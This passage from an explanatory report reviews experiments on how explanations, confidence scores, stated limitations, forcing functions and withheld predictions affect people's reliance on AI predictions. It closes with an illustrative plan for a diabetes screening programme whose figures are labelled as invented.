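The practitioners trusted the best system most, which is consistent with calibrated trust. But that system was also the only one that explained its forecasts, so the study can't show whether the practitioners were responding to the forecasts, the explanations or both. The researchers hid the systems' names, but the written explanations made that system easy to recognise.

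It would have been better to show some practitioners EpiMap-LLM's forecasts without reasons and others ARIMA's forecasts with reasons. If trust in ARIMA had also risen to 4, the reasons would have been persuasive regardless of quality. About three in ten of EpiMap-LLM's surge warnings were false, and the study doesn't show whether practitioners trusted those warnings less than the true ones.

Even so, the content of the reasons is promising. A SHAP chart might show that last week's admissions lowered the forecast without showing that half the hospitals had not yet reported. A sentence about late reports gives a manager a fact about the data that she can check with a phone call. Hu and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary and call for larger studies in real surveillance work.

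None of these experiments took place in a working health programme, where staff have real clients and little time, and may not learn for months whether a prediction was right. Researchers have mostly used field tests of prediction models to answer other questions. ARMMAN's trial in India, for example, compared two ways of training a model. It did not compare call lists with and without explanations. The Nigerian HIV model never triggered extra support, so staff had no warning to accept or reject.

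## What to add to an explanation or use in its place

A health service considering adding to or replacing a chart of factors should look for evidence that the change helps users better distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. That evidence is mixed for most of the alternatives below.

### Stating the model's limitations

If users know in advance where a model goes wrong, they should be able to take more care in those cases. Ventura and colleagues tested this in their skin-lesion experiment by giving each participant one of five introductions to the model:

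| Introduction | What it added to the basic information |
|---|---|
| Low information | Nothing |
| Positive examples | Two predictions the model was confident about |
| Negative examples | Two predictions it was not confident about |
| Both kinds | One of each |
| Limitations | One of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction greatly |

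They then rated 15 predictions, each with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which showed how closely the photograph resembled those in the training data. Nobody told them which predictions were right.

Only the limitations introduction had a reliable effect, and only on the ratings of individual predictions. People who read it gave an average trust rating of about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 in the low-information group. Learning about a weakness went with higher trust, but the weakness may not explain the difference, because the limitations group also saw two examples that the low-information group did not. The group that saw both kinds of example received the same introduction as the limitations group except for the demonstration, and the two groups' ratings did not differ clearly.

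It is also uncertain whether the extra trust was better calibrated. Ventura and colleagues compared the trust ratings with six measures of the model's performance. They found that the limitations and low-information groups differed in calibration on only three measures, and they describe the differences as inconsistent.

The cases people saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. The 15 predictions came in five sets with different mixes of right and wrong answers. Which set people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the model's performance, while the introduction accounted for about 3%. Part of the 31% may be an artefact, because if everyone had given a trust rating of 0.70, the ratings of people with an accurate set would still have been closer to the model's performance than those of people with a poor one. The set accounted for only 6%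 of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

People's calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases, which is understandable since they never found out whether a prediction was right.

Warnings can also lower trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* compared the standard disclaimer in its title with a series of cards about the risks of health chatbots, each with an example of a bad answer. Among 500 US adults, the cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health risks reduced it more than general ones. But people who saw the cards felt no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85, against 3.97 with the disclaimer).

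A stated limitation is probably most useful when the user can tell whether it applies to the person she is seeing. A health worker can act on "this model does not account for diabetes in pregnancy", but she can do little with a general warning that the model is sometimes wrong. Such statements are very easy to display, and most of the work is in finding out what the limitations are and updating the list when the model changes.

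### Asking for the user's own judgment first

People who commit to an answer before they see the advice can compare the advice with their own answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach and two others with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested an answer and gave reasons, but it missed the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

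Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*, because they interrupt people who would otherwise accept the advice without thinking. When the suggestion was wrong, the results were:

| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
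| No AI system | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and reasons shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing functions | 27% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than those who had no advice. Accuracy across all the meals was almost the same with forcing functions (57%) as without (56%), which suggests that people also made less use of the right suggestions. The three forcing functions didn't differ clearly from one another, so the experiment isn't evidence that asking first works better than the other two.

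When a design's suggestion was wrong, people also tended to do better if it was a design they trusted less and wanted to use less. A service that chose between designs by user satisfaction would therefore risk choosing the one with the most over-reliance. On the full task, which included picking a good replacement, forcing functions clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of biased advice on 373 participants. *Who Does What*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, warns that forcing functions can make over-reliance worse in some settings.

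Schoeffer and colleagues' worry that people may cling to a first answer also has some support. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. They told participants that the model had been right about 76% of the time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction. Adding the explanation left accuracy about the same (48.8%) but made people more confident. Participants would probably have done much better by copying the model. The surer they were of their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up when the model disagreed.

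The main drawback for health workers is time, since an extra question on every visit adds up over a day. Workers who find it tiresome may tap any answer to get past it. Asking on a small random sample of visits would be less of a burden and would still give the programme the first answers it needs to measure reliance.

### Showing confidence or uncertainty for each prediction

A confidence score gives users a direct reason to treat some predictions differently from others. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to judge whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. After giving their own answer, participants could switch to the model's. Half also learned how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

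People who saw the model's confidence score switched to its prediction more often when the score was high, while the others switched about equally often regardless of the model's confidence. By this measure, the scores helped people calibrate their trust. Yet final answers were no more accurate, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. To improve accuracy, users who rightly distrust a prediction also need a better answer to replace it.

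In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of Shapley values instead of the confidence score. They switched about equally often at every level of confidence, as did people with no extra information. Nine people are too few to rule out a benefit from the chart, but a comparison group of the same size showed a clear effect of confidence scores.

Newer experiments suggest that the best form of help depends on the task. Cohen and colleagues also gave people predictions that were right six times in ten, alone or with different kinds of support. On visual puzzles, people who saw the model's probability for each answer corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, while those who read an explanation by a language model corrected 16.2%. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and overall accuracy did not differ clearly. On logic questions, the explanations won easily:

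| Support on logic questions | Accuracy | Model's mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

The success of explanations for logic questions may not carry over to charts of factors such as SHAP's. A reader can check an argument about a logic question from the question alone, but checking the length of a SHAP bar takes information that is not in the patient's record.

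Vague expressions of doubt seem less useful than numbers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), showing users the uncertainty of forecasts made them less confident in their decisions, but their confidence was unrelated to their performance.

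Risk predictions raise a further problem, because a risk already expresses uncertainty about what will happen. If a model gives Daniel a 34% risk of diabetes, it also gives him a 66% chance of not developing the disease. Printing "66% confident" beside "34% risk" would confuse him and add no information. He might want to know how firmly the data support the 34%. The plausible range might be 30% to 38% if the model learned from thousands of men like him, but 15% to 60% if it learned from only a handful. The range matters most when it includes the threshold for action.

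People can learn to interpret confidence scores, even misleading ones, if they find out quickly whether the model was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from a model's stated confidence whether its answer was correct, and told them after each of 50 attempts whether it was. With an overconfident model, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten attempts to 87% in the last ten. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the model was probably wrong, accuracy still rose from 42% to 69%, although 44% of people never learned the pattern.

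A health worker may wait years to find out whether a ten-year risk prediction was accurate, so she can't learn from outcomes on the job. But a service could train her on past cases with known outcomes. Study participants completed fifty attempts in less than ten minutes, although cases with real records would take longer.

### Withholding unreliable predictions

Another option is to show no prediction when the model can't make a reliable one. *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 11 people with heart failure designed a tool to predict their own risk. Two groups worked separately, and both asked for the tool to withhold unreliable predictions. The participants also wanted plain descriptions of risk with clear next steps instead of a number, and control over how much explanation they saw.

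A withheld prediction can mislead people too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the idea with 259 clinicians who treated patients with severe breathing problems on paper. A model predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For predictions that were likely to do harm, about nine in ten of which were wrong, one group saw the prediction and the other saw a message that the model deferred to them:

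| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although all of them had first ticked a box to confirm that it was not. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had. Most community health workers would be new to such tools.

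Withholding is also harder in practice than it was in the experiment. Jabbour and colleagues could withhold every wrong prediction because they already knew the diagnoses. A real system can only check for warning signs, such as a missing measurement, a body mass index of 13 or a patient older than anyone in the training data, so it will still show some high-confidence predictions that are wrong.

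When a screening programme withholds a prediction, it can reduce the danger by including an action in the message, such as "The app cannot estimate this person's risk. Offer a blood test." The programme then has to pay for more tests. It also has to record whose predictions it withholds, because people who rarely appear in health records, such as recent migrants, may seldom get a prediction.

### Giving local performance figures

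Users can judge a prediction better if they know how often similar predictions have been right in their own area. Suppose a district wants to find people with undiagnosed diabetes. It runs its model on 2,000 local adults and gives all of them a blood test, whatever the model predicts:

| Model's result | People | Had diabetes | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 500 | 80 | About 16 in every 100 have diabetes |
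| Below the threshold | 1,500 | 30 | About 2 in every 100 have diabetes |

A health worker can remember these figures and repeat them to a patient. They make clear that most people above the threshold don't have diabetes and that a few below it do, which people often misunderstand. The district also learns that the model finds 80 of the 110 people with diabetes, or 73%.

Most of the cost comes from testing the 1,500 people below the threshold, but without those tests nobody would know how many cases the model misses. The true rate could plausibly be from 13 to 19 in 100 above the threshold and from 1 to 3 in 100 below it. Estimates for smaller groups, such as women over 70, would be much less certain.

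Staff ask for this kind of evidence. Thai (2026) interviewed 27 nurses and clinicians who had used a model that predicts death and long stays in intensive care after surgery. A hospital in Singapore has used the model routinely since 2023. The interviewees trusted it less because they couldn't see what went into it and because there was little evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. They also wanted clearer instructions about what to do with a result.

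Still, people who are told how accurate a model is may not use that information well. Cohen and colleagues' participants knew the 76% figure and still rejected much of the model's good advice. Ventura and colleagues' participants did not simply repeat the accuracy they had read about. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a finding that the accuracy people observe affects their acceptance of advice more than a model's stated confidence does. Local figures will probably work better if workers also practise on local cases.

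### Letting a trained intermediary check explanations

A service can also give the explanations to someone better able to use them. The health worker would see the result, while a nurse or analyst would examine the SHAP chart, the record and the model's known weaknesses whenever a case looked odd. Islam and colleagues consulted doctors in Bangladesh, who wanted a physician to have a similar role.

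The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The dermatology experiments also found more benefit for specialists than for the public. But expertise protects only partly. When Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians harmful predictions, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 points among physicians.

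An intermediary therefore needs training on wrong predictions and enough time to look at both the record and the chart. If workers in a district make 10,000 visits a month and refer 2% of them for checking, the checks take about 17 hours a month at five minutes each. A particular person also has to hold the role. Thai found that unclear roles and professional hierarchy had left nobody feeling responsible for the surgical model. A health worker who assumes that someone else has checked a prediction may look less carefully herself.

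### A plan for a district diabetes programme

Community health workers in the imaginary district now begin screening by visiting adults aged 40 and over and offering a blood test to anyone above the threshold. The district chose boosted trees because, in local tests, they found many more cases than a points score did. All the figures in the plan are invented, and a real service should set its own before it sees any results.

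**What the health worker sees.** For Meena, the 52-year-old woman whose father has diabetes, the screen reads:

> Meena's result is above the level at which a blood test is offered. Of every 100 local people with a result like this, about 16 have diabetes. The result is based on her being 52, having a BMI of 31 and a father with diabetes, taking no blood pressure tablets, and being active most days. You can tap a fact to correct it. The app has no information about diabetes in pregnancy. If Meena has had it, she should be offered the test whatever the result.

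The first sentence describes the result instead of giving an order. In *Just Following AI Orders*, instructions from a biased model led clinicians and lay people to call the police more often on African-American and Muslim men in mental health emergencies. When the same kind of advice appeared as a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed unbiased. But Thai's interviewees wanted clear directions, so the programme's written rules require workers to offer a test to everyone above the threshold and allow them to offer one to anyone below it who worries them. Workers also offer the test when the app withholds a result.

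Before starting, each worker practises on 50 past cases and learns the right answer after each one. On one visit in ten, the app asks for her own judgment before showing its prediction. She can send any puzzling case to a named nurse, who sees the SHAP chart.

The programme keeps records for auditors that do not appear on the worker's screen. Auditors receive the SHAP charts for individuals and for the whole district, with the baseline and settings used to make them. They also receive the model's risk calibration and missed cases by sex, age and area, the number of withheld results in each group, and a log of every correction and override.

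**When to remove the explanation.** The programme is considering one more sentence for the screen: "Her BMI and her father's diabetes raised the estimate most." It first tests the sentence on 200 workers, half of whom see it. Each judges 20 past cases. In ten of them, an error in the record has made the app's advice wrong, and the worker's notes contain enough information to reveal it. The programme drops the sentence, and keeps the rest of the screen, if any of these things happens:

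1. Workers who see the sentence do not reject clearly more of the wrong advice than the others do, or they reject more of the right advice as well. Each group makes 1,000 judgments about wrong advice, so a gap of less than about 4 percentage points could easily be chance.
2. More than one worker in ten draws a dangerous conclusion from such a sentence, for example that a patient should stop taking blood pressure tablets because they raised the estimate.
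3. Auditors change the named facts in 200 records to other realistic values, and in more than ten of them the estimate hardly moves.
4. After the launch, workers who see the sentence correct fewer errors in records than a randomly chosen tenth of workers who still don't see it.
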